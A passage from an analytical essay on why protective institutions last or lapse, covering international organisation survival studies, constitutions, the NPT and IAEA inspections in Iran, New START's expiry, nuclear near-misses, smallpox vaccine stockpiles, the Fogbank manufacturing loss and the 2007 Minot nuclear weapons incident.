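Two problems make this result less certain. First, governments may give more staff to organisations they already value and intend to keep, in which case staff numbers are a sign of support and not the cause of survival. Debre and Dijkstra leave this question open. Second, exact staff numbers exist for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the gaps concern organisations that failed. Where numbers were missing and the historical literature gave no sign of a sizeable bureaucracy, Debre and Dijkstra classed the organisation as small. But failed organisations tend to leave poorer records, so some of them may have had more staff than the data suggest, which would make a small staff look like a greater risk to survival than it is.

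Debre and Dijkstra also found no significant effect from conflict between members or from economic decline. This can be consistent with the wave of endings around the world wars, because conflict between two members is a much smaller disturbance than a world war. Great shocks may also put organisations at risk, while the strength of each one determines whether it survives. Consistent with this, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that shocks are a leading immediate cause of organisations ending, and that the organisations most likely to end are new, have few members or lack a central structure.

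All these studies define survival loosely. They usually count an organisation as alive if it has at least three members, a secretariat, and a full meeting at least once every ten years, so it can do nothing for nine years between meetings and still qualify. The Arab Maghreb Union stopped meeting in 1994 and resumed in 2012, so under a strict ten-year rule it would have counted as dead and later as alive again. The political scientist Julia Gray uses the word "zombies" for organisations that exist in name but do very little.

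A large staff may even help to create zombie organisations, because officials have jobs and pensions to defend even when the organisation no longer does anything useful. The data also don't measure whether inspectors in a living organisation still have the skill and money to inspect. A nuclear or AI safety body could therefore appear to be functioning in the statistics for decades after it had stopped protecting anyone.

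### Constitutions and easy amendment

Constitutions are a useful comparison because they, too, have to restrain people powerful enough to ignore them. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) counts 792 constitutional systems in independent states between 1789 and 2006. New ones had replaced 518 of them, governments had suspended 82, and 192 were still in force. Using survival analysis, the paper estimates that more than half of all constitutions last less than 20 years. A summary of the paper gives a mean of 17 years.

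According to Elkins and colleagues, the main danger to a constitution is a leader who wants to do something it forbids. Brazil's 1934 constitution would have prevented President Getúlio Vargas from being re-elected in 1938. In 1937 he declared it void and issued a new one that gave him more power and more time in office. No outside authority enforces a constitution against a president who commands the army. It holds only if enough citizens and officials resist together, and each has reason to keep quiet if the others are likely to. A written text can help by defining violations, so that people can recognise one and expect others to recognise it too.

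Constitutions tend to last longer when many groups take part in drafting and approving them, because more people then know what they contain and want to defend them. Specific wording also goes with a longer life, because it makes violations easier to recognise. So does easy amendment, because it gives a frustrated leader a legal alternative to scrapping the whole document. Elkins and colleagues estimate that good design and an inclusive process can add tens of years to a constitution's life.

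Here too, cause and effect are hard to separate. Countries that manage to write a constitution with broad participation are probably less divided to begin with, and might have kept any constitution longer. Elkins and colleagues try to control for other influences, including the age of the state, its level of development and its ethnic divisions, but these controls can't capture everything that makes a country stable.

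Debre and Dijkstra expected flexibility to help international organisations in the same way, but found little sign that it did. Withdrawal rights, loosely worded mandates and treaty amendment procedures made no detectable difference to survival. Organisations that used majority voting, however, were more likely than others to die in their first years and less likely after about a decade.

Differences in how researchers measured flexibility probably explain part of this contrast with constitutions. Studies of constitutions measured how easy amendment is, while Debre and Dijkstra recorded only whether a treaty allows amendment at all. A procedure that requires every member's consent would therefore count as flexible even if nobody could ever use it. Most founding treaties also follow a similar template, and only about a quarter lack provisions for amendment or withdrawal, which leaves little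 variation to study. Majority voting, the only form of flexibility that had an effect, is a closer measure of whether members can act when one of them objects.

A president who can't amend the constitution has to obey it or break it. A government that dislikes an international organisation can leave, withhold its money or ignore the rules, and the organisation usually carries on. Easy amendment therefore does more to help constitutions last than organisations, because it removes a common reason that constitutions end.

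Even for constitutions, the benefit of flexibility depends partly on how survival is defined. Elkins and colleagues count a change as an amendment if it follows the procedure in the existing constitution, and as a replacement if it does not. South Korea has completely overhauled its constitution by amendment, which counts as survival. But amendments usually change much less than replacements do. Across 92 features of the texts, an amended constitution has a correlation of 0.98 with the previous version, compared with 0.53 for a replacement.

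A small amendment can remove the most important protection in a constitution or treaty. If a president changes one article to abolish term limits, the constitution survives but no longer limits how long he can rule. If an AI agreement were easy to amend, governments could keep its list of dangerous capabilities up to date, but they could also exempt their own laboratories. One solution would be to make the technical details easy to change and the main prohibitions much harder, although that raises the question of how far one generation may bind the next.

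Evidence from the United States suggests that a commitment may also last longer if it was hard to make. The government can enter an international agreement as a treaty, which needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, or as a congressional-executive agreement, which needs only ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress. *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (Julian Nyarko, 2019) found that treaties last longer. Presidents may choose the harder route for commitments that would have lasted anyway, so the procedure may not fully explain the difference. But a two-thirds vote does require support from a wide range of politicians, as an inclusive drafting process does for a constitution. Senate consent does not keep a treaty in force past its expiry date, and New START, which had that consent, still ran out in 2026.

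### Passing the work to a successor

If a protective institution had a half-life of 19 years, about the same as a constitution, and a constant risk of ending of about 3.6% a year, its chance of lasting a century would be 2.6%. With the 65-year median that Debre and Dijkstra found for international organisations, the chance would be about 34%. A 90% chance would require a half-life of about 660 years. Institutions that survive their early decades should do better than a constant risk implies, but it would still be unwise to rely on any single one to last a century.

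The protective work can outlast the institution that does it. Six successive institutions lasting about 17 years each would cover a century, with five handovers between them. If each handover has a 90% chance of preserving the work, the chance that it survives all five is 0.9⁵, or 59%. That is more than twenty times the chance that a single institution with a 19-year half-life lasts the century. The result depends heavily on how reliable the handovers are. At 80% per handover, the work has only a 33% chance of surviving, and raising that chance to 90% would require each handover to succeed about 98% of the time.

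None of these studies measures how often a handover preserves the work, so nine in ten is only an assumption. The 218 defunct organisations give a rough idea of how often a handover happens at all. Successors replaced 61 of them and another 40 merged with or joined an existing organisation, a total of 46%, far below nine in ten. Some of the others left no successor because their members no longer needed them, so nothing was lost. But the dangers of nuclear weapons and AI misuse will not go away, and security organisations are the least likely to have a successor.

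Handovers between international bodies can go smoothly when governments plan them. In 1961 the Organisation for European Economic Cooperation became the OECD, with the same Paris headquarters, most of the same members and a revised mandate. Some of the League of Nations' functions passed to the United Nations in 1946. The work of standardising the names of medicines, however, was interrupted. An international secretariat took it on in 1902, but the First World War cut off its travel and funding, and its activities soon stopped. Governments tried again between the wars, and the World Health Organization took over the task after 1948. A gap that long would be more serious in nuclear inspections than in drug naming, because it could give a state time to build a bomb before anyone noticed.

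The calculation also assumes that the five handovers are independent, but they may not be. A single war can end several organisations at once, including the one that was supposed to take over. It can also kill the experts or leave them on opposite sides. Arrangements for a handover therefore have to exist before the crisis. An agreement could, for example, keep the old inspectors in their posts with full legal authority until their successors were ready, and require copies of their records to be stored in several countries. Large staffs may be an advantage here too, since officials are usually closely involved in setting up the organisation that replaces their own.

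Governments may also use the handover to a successor to change what an organisation does. Debre and Dijkstra found that organisations are more likely to be replaced by successors when their members' preferences diverge. Negotiators therefore often have to design the new body while they disagree about what it should do. The new body may be stronger, as when the World Trade Organization replaced an older trade agreement and took on a wider mandate. But a state that resented inspections under the old body could try to end them by refusing to join the new one until the other states dropped them.

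## Which nuclear limits have lasted since 1970

Nuclear arms control is the longest test of whether governments can contain a weapon able to destroy whole societies, and some of its limits have lasted much better than others. The ban on new nuclear-armed states dates from 1970 and has mostly held. The last limits on American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026, nearly six years after inspectors stopped checking them. Iran is still legally banned from acquiring the bomb, but inspectors no longer know where the country's most dangerous uranium is.

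### The bargain and the inspectors

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the five promise in Article VI to pursue disarmament, and all members may share in peaceful nuclear technology. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) gives the number of parties as 191.

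Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons make an exact promise not to build them, and inspectors can check whether they keep it. Article VI commits the five recognized nuclear powers to pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith, but it sets no deadline, and nobody inspects the five to see whether they are complying.

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea joined in 1985, announced in 2003 that it was leaving, and tested its first bomb in 2006. A member can withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, so the treaty binds only states that choose to stay in it.

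The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, does the checking, which it calls safeguards. Each state declares what nuclear material it has and where it keeps or uses it. Inspectors then compare these accounts with the material itself and leave seals and cameras to monitor it between visits. They aim to detect the loss of enough material for one bomb. For highly enriched uranium, the agency sets that amount at 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction, and tries to detect the loss within about a month.

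This system at first covered only what states declared. Iraq, a member in good standing, ran a secret weapons programme alongside its declared nuclear activities until inspectors uncovered it after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared places, but each state decides whether to accept it.

Inspectors can't stop anyone from building a bomb. They report to the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which can report a state to the UN Security Council. Each of the five nuclear-weapon states has a veto there.

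### What happened to inspection in Iran

Inspection in Iran collapsed over about eight months. *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), published by the Iranian news site Tabnak, reproduces in Persian an IAEA report that lists the steps. On 12 June 2025 the agency's Board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing for years to explain nuclear material at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The agency halted its work when the attacks began and had withdrawn all its inspectors by the end of June. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

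Inspections then partly resumed. Iran and the agency agreed on new procedures in Cairo in September 2025, and by November inspectors had visited many of the undamaged sites, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Board (IAEA, 2025). But UN sanctions on Iran had meanwhile returned. On 20 November the Board demanded a detailed account of Iran's uranium, and the same day Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated.

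The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. Since February, inspectors have worked only at the Bushehr power plant, according to a joint statement by four Western governments reported in Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*.

The chief worry is a stock of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from the roughly 90% needed for weapons. It contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, which by the agency's measure would be enough for ten bombs after further enrichment. Grossi said in April 2026 that inspectors had sealed this material on their last visit before the June 2025 attacks (UN Geneva, 2026). By November the agency had been unable to check it for about 18 months, although it aims to detect any loss within one month.

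None of this shows that Iran is building a bomb. In its November 2026 report, the agency says only that it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted material from peaceful use. According to Fakti.bg's *IAEA*, Grossi also told the Security Council that the agency had seen no repairs at the bombed sites, but that this was no substitute for visiting them. The agency knows less about a site near Isfahan that Iran declared as an enrichment plant just before the first attacks, because inspectors have never been able to verify it.

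The two sides disagree about who has to move first. The Western governments say that no state may suspend its safeguards obligations on its own. Iran, Russia and China say that full inspections can resume only once the attacks and threats have ended and Iran has guarantees against new ones. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, but Russia and China opposed holding the meeting that followed.

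Each side is partly right. The bombing drove the inspectors out, and Iran has kept them from most sites since. The strikes may have set back Iran's ability to make a bomb, but they also ended the most reliable way of knowing whether it was making one. Other governments could conclude that admitting inspectors doesn't make a country safer.

The IAEA as a whole still looks healthy, and a study that only counted surviving organisations would find no problem with it. According to Grossi's figures in Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*, its inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2025 and visited over 1,400 facilities, and the agency reached conclusions about 179 states.

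### A treaty without an end date

The NPT originally ran for 25 years, because some governments were unwilling to renounce the bomb forever before seeing how the treaty worked. When that term ended in 1995, its members extended it indefinitely rather than for fixed periods. They did so without a vote, as part of a package that included stronger five-yearly reviews and a resolution in favour of a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

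Extending the treaty indefinitely made it more durable but took away the best bargaining tool of the states without nuclear weapons, the threat not to renew. If the parties had instead extended it for another 25 years, the next renewal would have been due in 2020, between two failed review conferences. Renewal would have needed only a simple majority, so the treaty would probably have survived, but the five nuclear-weapon states might have had to offer something in return.

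Review conferences normally adopt a final document by consensus, so a single state can block it. The United States did so in 2015 over a proposed conference on creating the Middle East zone that members had endorsed in 1995. Russia did so in 2022 over references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine.

In May 2026 the main obstacle at the NPT Review Conference was paragraph 15 of the final draft, which said that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons", according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Anonymous diplomats told the association that the United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected that language and also objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the American and Israeli attacks on its facilities.

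The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, concluded that there was no consensus and never put the draft forward, so nobody formally blocked it. He called the Iran wording "a very important reason" but said other sections had caused difficulties too. The American delegate said his government had been ready to accept the draft and that Iran had held the other members hostage.

Agreement on the text would have achieved less than one might expect from the argument over it. By the fourth revision, negotiators had already removed calls for a successor to New START, a pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, and a halt to producing material for bombs. They had also removed the principle that extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely in 1995 did not entitle the five recognized nuclear powers to keep their weapons indefinitely.

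A third failure in a row may be less damaging to the treaty than Viet suggested in calling it "disastrous." The conferences of 1980, 1990 and 2005 also ended without a final document, and members' legal obligations are the same whether or not a conference agrees on one. Only North Korea has ever announced that it was leaving the treaty. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) argues that each of the latest three deadlocks arose from a single regional dispute, which these conferences are badly placed to settle.

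The failures do prevent the members from updating the treaty. The next conference is in 2031, by which time they will have gone 21 years without agreeing on a full set of new commitments. That may matter most to the states that gave up the bomb and are still waiting for the five nuclear-weapon states to disarm.

### How New START lost its inspections

New START covered only Russia and the United States. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed it in 2010, and it took effect on 5 February 2011. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) sets out its limits, which were the same for both countries:

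- 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, meaning those ready for use on long-range missiles and bombers
- 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers
- 800 launchers and heavy bombers in total, deployed or not

The treaty left out short-range weapons and warheads in storage. It also counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry.

Each country could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. An inspector could, for example, pick one missile at a base and count the warheads on it. Satellite images show how many silos and submarines a country has but not what is inside a missile, so these visits supplied information that was hard to get any other way. The two governments also exchanged figures on their forces twice a year and told each other when they moved or scrapped a missile.

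Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In February 2021 the two governments extended the treaty by five years, the only extension it allowed, but inspectors never went back. In August 2022, six months into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia formally barred American inspectors, arguing that Western sanctions kept its own inspectors from travelling. That November, nuclear-policy specialists Lewis and Stein (2022) were still asking in the podcast *New New START or New Finish?* how anyone could hold inspections during such a war. Russia called off talks on the question that were due later that month.

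President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the New START treaty in February 2023. Russia stopped sending data, and the United States then withheld its own. Only the treaty's limits remained, and Russia said it would keep to them.

| Period | Legal status | Inspections | Data exchange | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2011 to March 2020 | In force | Up to 18 a year by each side | Yes | Yes |
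| March 2020 to February 2023 | In force | None | Yes | Yes |
| February 2023 to February 2026 | In force, suspended by Russia | None | No | Observed by choice, on Russia's account |
| Since 5 February 2026 | Expired | None | No | None |

The treaty therefore lasted 15 years, but inspectors verified it on site for only nine. Each side missed about 100 inspections it could have made. The limits still had some value without inspections, since each government could watch the other's silos, submarines and bombers with its own intelligence services, and neither had an obvious reason to exceed the limits first. But the United States had to rely more and more on old data to judge how many warheads Russia had.

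The two countries had gone through a gap between treaties before. START I, which also provided for inspections, expired in December 2009, 14 months before New START took effect. Negotiators were already close to finishing the replacement, and inspections resumed in 2011. When New START expired, no replacement was under negotiation.

Russia had offered to keep to the warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same. In October 2026 Russia was still saying that it had received no reply, according to the Vietnamese report *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm* (Soha, 2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to take no drastic steps for six months while the two sides talked. Any such deal produced no visible result. In August *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reported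 that the limits had not been extended and that there was no dialogue.

### Whether talks on new limits have begun

The three largest nuclear powers have agreed to talk, but no negotiation on new limits had begun by late November 2026. On 19 November, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen, the first meeting of all three countries' leaders. Their declaration, printed in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), has one point on nuclear weapons, in which they repeat that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation.

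The declaration sets out no steps towards limits, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out. A week later, Putin's adviser Yuri Ushakov said that no separate three-way consultations on nuclear risk were planned yet, but that the foreign ministries could arrange some, as the Russian agency Bashinform's *Ушаков* (2026) reports.

Earlier dialogues give little reason for confidence. American and Russian officials met three times under President Joe Biden to discuss strategic stability, but Washington broke off the talks after Russia invaded Ukraine. China and the United States met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. The sentence about nuclear war is no guarantee either, since all five nuclear-weapon states affirmed it in January 2022, weeks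 before Russia invaded Ukraine.

### The dispute over including China

The United States wants China in any new agreement. The Pentagon expects China to have 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade (Ozimek, 2026, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*). American planners have to deter Russia and China at the same time, so a limit that was high enough to deter Russia alone may look too low to them. The Senate would also be reluctant to approve a treaty that left China free to expand its arsenal. China discloses less about its forces than Russia and the United States used to, and joining would require it to reveal more.

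China replies that Russia and the United States should cut first. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that China has just over 600 warheads, while the other two have more than 5,000 each. Equal ceilings would therefore let China keep building or require enormous cuts from the other two. Unequal ceilings would require China to accept permanent inferiority by treaty. Openness is also riskier for a smaller force, which depends partly on an attacker not knowing where all its missiles are.

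The pace of China's build-up is less certain than the American argument implies. SIPRI's estimate of China's arsenal rose by about 100 warheads in 2024 but only about 20 in 2025. Reaching 1,000 by the end of 2030 would take an average increase of around 76 a year. The smaller rise in 2025 may reflect a pause or poor information, and even modest talks could provide better information.

Adding China to a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia also invites other demands. Russia wants British and French weapons to count toward the limits because both countries are American allies. France announced in March 2026 that it would stop publishing the size of its arsenal. A five-country treaty would be far harder to negotiate than New START was, and each country could refuse to sign unless another did.

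China's growing arsenal is a good reason to start talks with it, but it doesn't justify leaving Russia and the United States without limits in the meantime. They still have most of the world's warheads, and they could restore the old ceilings and inspections for a few years, with a right to reconsider if China's arsenal passed an agreed size. China could begin with easier steps, such as notifying others of missile launches or setting up the crisis channel that Xi proposed in Shenzhen. His published statement left out China's usual condition that Russia and the United States make deep cuts before it will negotiate. This may signal flexibility, though Trump said the same day that the Chinese were asking whether he would give up 2,000 weapons.

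### Why so few states have the bomb

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine countries have them now. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory.

A simple comparison of states inside and outside the NPT makes the treaty look remarkably effective. Only four members of the United Nations have never joined: India, Israel and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons, and South Sudan, which does not. Of the 186 states that joined as non-nuclear members, only North Korea has nuclear weapons.

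One objection is that only states that were never going to build a bomb sign the NPT, so the treaty merely records decisions that governments made for other reasons. South Korea seems to fit this account. It began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s and gave it up under pressure from the United States, whose troops protected it. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975, but the alliance appears to have been the main reason it stopped.

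In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to separate the treaty's effect from states' motives for joining it. They adjusted for the kinds of state that tend to join and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is useful evidence, but no statistical adjustment can fully capture what a government secretly intended when it signed.

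The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can restrain even states that did not want a bomb when they joined, because intentions change and membership outlasts the government that chose it. In 2004, for example, after accepting the Additional Protocol, South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000. Inspectors followed up, and the work went no further. Inspections also give states grounds to believe that their rivals are doing without the bomb, and many states can do without it only as long as they believe this. Some states that appear not to have needed the treaty might therefore have sought the bomb without it.

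Alliance guarantees explain some cases that the NPT alone does not. Germany, Japan and South Korea could all have built bombs, and each relies on American protection. But such guarantees depend on allies trusting their protector. France built its own arsenal partly because it doubted that the United States would risk American cities to defend Paris. If American allies came to share that doubt today, rich and technically advanced members would want to leave the NPT, a problem the treaty has largely avoided so far.

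### Why nobody has used one since 1945

The NPT can reduce the number of governments able to start a nuclear war, but it does not restrain those that already have the weapons. Deterrence is the usual explanation for their restraint, and it fits the record of the United States and the Soviet Union, which fought through allies and proxies for four decades but avoided a direct war. India and Pakistan have fought since both tested bombs in 1998, most recently in May 2025, but kept the fighting limited each time.

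Deterrence explains less of a country's nuclear restraint when its enemy has no nuclear weapons. Britain didn't use them against Argentina in 1982, and the Soviet Union didn't use them in Afghanistan. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that by then a norm made nuclear use seem illegitimate, so that leaders hardly considered it. She draws on American records from the wars in Korea, Vietnam and the Persian Gulf, where officials worried about world opinion and sometimes about whether a nuclear attack would be moral.

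These cases are weaker evidence for the norm than they appear. Nuclear weapons would have been little use against guerrillas in the mountains, and a leader might avoid them only for fear of setting a precedent for an enemy. The public may not feel much of a taboo either. For *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked a sample of Americans about an imaginary war with Iran. A majority said they would approve of a nuclear strike on an Iranian city if it saved 20,000 American soldiers.

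Answering a survey is much easier than ordering a nuclear strike, and leaders know more about the consequences. Still, the norm against using nuclear weapons has come under strain in recent years. Russia made repeated nuclear threats over Ukraine, and in 2024 it widened the circumstances in which it might use the weapons. It has not used them, which is consistent with the norm, but also with deterrence and with a judgement that they would not have won the war.

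Luck played some part as well. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped small explosive charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The submarine was out of contact with Moscow and carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one officer aboard, the exhausted captain thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on this submarine rather than one of the three others in the group, helped to calm him. The witnesses gave their accounts decades later and disagree about how close the captain came to firing.

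The second case is a false alarm. On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar showed no missiles. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the alarm. Had Petrov reported an attack, the leadership might still have waited for the radar to confirm it, so nobody can say that he alone prevented a war. But relations between Moscow and Washington were tense that autumn, and Soviet leaders would have had only minutes to decide.

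Avoiding nuclear war may not have taken extraordinary luck. If ten such incidents each had a 5% chance of leading to nuclear war, the chance of getting through all ten would be about 60%. At 20% each, it would be about 11%. Nobody knows the true chances, which surely differed between incidents. Deterrence and the norm against use probably made leaders slower to believe in an attack and slower to order one, which would reduce the risk of war in each incident but not eliminate it.

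In both incidents, the outcome also depended on a person having the time and authority to doubt a machine or a frightened colleague. An early draft at the 2026 review conference referred to keeping human control over nuclear weapons, but negotiators had dropped the reference by the fourth revision.

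## Why working protections lapse

A defence can stop working while the institution in charge of it carries on, as New START did for almost six years after its inspections stopped. Every defence needs money, staff, skill and attention to keep working. This upkeep tends to fail in four ways. Success makes a defence look unnecessary, and budgets rise after a disaster but shrink as people forget it. Experts leave without writing down what they know, and staff get used to small departures from procedure.

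### Smallpox after eradication

Governments stopped vaccinating against smallpox because vaccination had worked. The last natural case occurred in 1977, and the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The United States had already ended routine vaccination in 1972, and by the end of 1983 only two countries still carried it out.

Stopping routine smallpox vaccination was sensible. The vaccine contained a live virus, and the National Academies' *Future State of Smallpox Medical Countermeasures* (2024) gives a historical rate of one or two deaths per million first vaccinations. Vaccinating four million American babies a year would have killed four to eight of them each year to prevent a disease that no longer existed in nature.

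One American and one Russian laboratory still keep live samples of the smallpox virus, and governments have repeatedly put off a 1999 deadline for destroying them. Advances in genetics may also allow someone to build the virus from scratch. With routine vaccination gone, protection depends on stored vaccine. In 1980 an expert commission recommended that WHO keep enough for 200 million people. In 1986 a WHO committee judged a large reserve unnecessary because an emergency was so unlikely, and the stock shrank to about 2.5 million doses, according to WHO. The 1980 commission had considered laboratory accidents and natural sources, but did not know that the Soviet Union was preparing smallpox as a weapon, which defectors revealed about a decade later.

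The reserve has since grown, mostly through pledges. Public Citizen's *Smallpox Vaccine Commitment Tracker* (2022) cites a WHO count of 2.7 million doses in Switzerland and another 28 million that France, Germany, Japan and the United States have promised to supply.

Stored vaccine replaces only part of what routine vaccination did. Routine vaccination protected people even if nobody had noticed an outbreak, whereas a stored dose is useless until a doctor recognises the disease, a laboratory confirms it and officials deliver the vaccine. Few practising American doctors have seen a case of smallpox, so the National Academies expect delays. The standard plan is to vaccinate each patient's contacts, then those contacts' own contacts. This method helped to eradicate smallpox, but simulations in the early 2000s suggested that health workers could not expand it fast enough after an attack on a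 large city.

People vaccinated against smallpox as children may still have protection against dying of it, though the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Box the Pox* (2024) warns that their immunity has probably waned. The loss of immunity is already visible in mpox, a related and usually milder disease that the smallpox vaccine also prevents. *Reemergence of Human Monkeypox and Declining Population Immunity* models the decline in Nigeria, assuming that 77.2% of the population had received the vaccine by 1970. By 2016 the country's estimated immunity was 2.6%, according to *Pathogenicity and virulence of monkeypox at the human-animal-ecology interface*, and a large outbreak began the next year.

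Between January 2022 and July 2026, countries reported 190,683 confirmed mpox cases and 529 deaths, according to WHO's *Global initiative launched to improve access to mpox vaccines* (2026). The loss of immunity after routine smallpox vaccination ended is only one cause, since the virus also began spreading by new routes. Ending routine vaccination still looks right, but it was a mistake to let the vaccine reserve that was supposed to replace it run down so far.

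### Stockpiles between emergencies

In 2001 the United States had 15 million doses of smallpox vaccine. After that autumn's terrorist attacks, it bought more than enough for every American, as Infection Control Today's *United States Pledges 20 Million Doses of Smallpox Vaccine to Global Stockpile* reports. It also bought a newer vaccine, MVA-BN, for people with weak immune systems, who can become seriously ill from the older live vaccine.

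The national stockpile once held 20 million doses of MVA-BN, a smallpox and mpox vaccine, but most of them expired. The National Academies report that only 1.4 million doses were ready in vials when mpox reached the United States in 2022, enough for 700,000 people at two doses each. About 372,000 more were in a Danish warehouse, but the US health department was reportedly slow to ask for them. Another 786,000 could not leave until American regulators had inspected the factory.

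The government still owned frozen bulk vaccine equivalent to as many as 15 million doses, but manufacturers could not put it into vials quickly. Planners had bought MVA-BN for a smallpox attack and had not expected to need it for mpox. Some expiry is also unavoidable, and keeping full stocks against every conceivable disease would waste a great deal of money.

Refilling a stockpile takes years. A $97 million American order includes bulk vaccine to replace what the country used against mpox in 2022 and 2023, with billing due in 2026, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *Bavarian Nordic secures $97M BARDA order for freeze-dried smallpox vaccine*. The order also covers freeze-dried doses, which keep for longer and are due in 2027. The American stockpile also gave out about 85 million high-grade masks during the 2009 influenza pandemic and had replaced few of them when Covid-19 arrived.

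Upkeep is cheap compared with an epidemic. Emergent BioSolutions (2026), which makes the older live vaccine, announced that the government ordered another $52.7 million of the vaccine and its supplies in June 2026. The two orders together cost less than 50 cents per American. Such purchases are still easy to postpone, because skipping one saves money immediately and does no visible harm unless an outbreak follows.

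### How the United States lost the ability to make Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a nuclear warhead for submarine missiles. American factories made it in the 1980s, and by 2000 the government needed more to refurbish ageing warheads. By then, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, had few records of the manufacturing process, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Almost all the staff who understood the process had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant remained of the factory.

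The NNSA recognised the danger and made a reasonable plan. It would open a new factory by March 2005, leaving two years to relearn the process, and meanwhile practise in the pilot plant and consider a substitute material. But the factory opened about a year late, after an unrealistic schedule and a dispute over safety rules. The NNSA interrupted the pilot work when it moved the money to other warheads. It also dropped the substitute early, confident that it could make Fogbank because it had done so before, even though it had found in its own review of an earlier warhead programme that such assumptions were "often wrong".

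The final trial batches had problems in March 2007. The first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year late. The trouble cost $69 million, a third of which was spent reviving the substitute.

Better records might not have been enough. Scientists at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, later found that the old process had depended on an impurity in one ingredient. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, and modern purification removed it.

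In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argue that bomb design depends heavily on tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people cannot fully put into words. The designers they interviewed had learned to judge a design by working beside experienced colleagues and seeing test results. If a whole generation stopped designing weapons, its successors would have to reinvent part of the craft. This would weaken a country that relied on deterrence, but it would help a disarmed world, because a state that wanted to rearm would need more time. It would probably still need less time than the first bomb-makers did, since everyone now knows a bomb is possible.

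Lost skill explains only part of the Fogbank affair. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which opposed using the case to justify new weapons factories, argued that bad management mattered at least as much. GAO noted that the delay in opening the factory was almost exactly as long as the delay to the programme, which gives this argument some support. The NNSA recovered the skill, given several years and plenty of money. A country that had lost the skill to make a vaccine and needed it within weeks would be in much greater trouble.

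### Six nuclear missiles that nobody missed

On 30 August 2007 a B-52 bomber flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana. The crew thought the missiles had no nuclear warheads. For more than 36 hours, nobody knew where the weapons were or noticed they were missing, Senator Carl Levin said in UPI's *Lack of focus on U.S. nukes 'extreme'* (2008).

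The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) traces the mistake to a change of plan. The aircraft was supposed to carry two racks of six missiles each, all without warheads. Staff at Minot decided to replace one of the planned racks with another, but the daily work documents still listed the original pair, one of which still had its warheads. Four groups should then have checked the missiles in turn: the crew that opened the storage building, the crew that towed the racks, the head of the ground crew and the aircrew. None did so properly. A crew at Barksdale followed the procedure and found the warheads.

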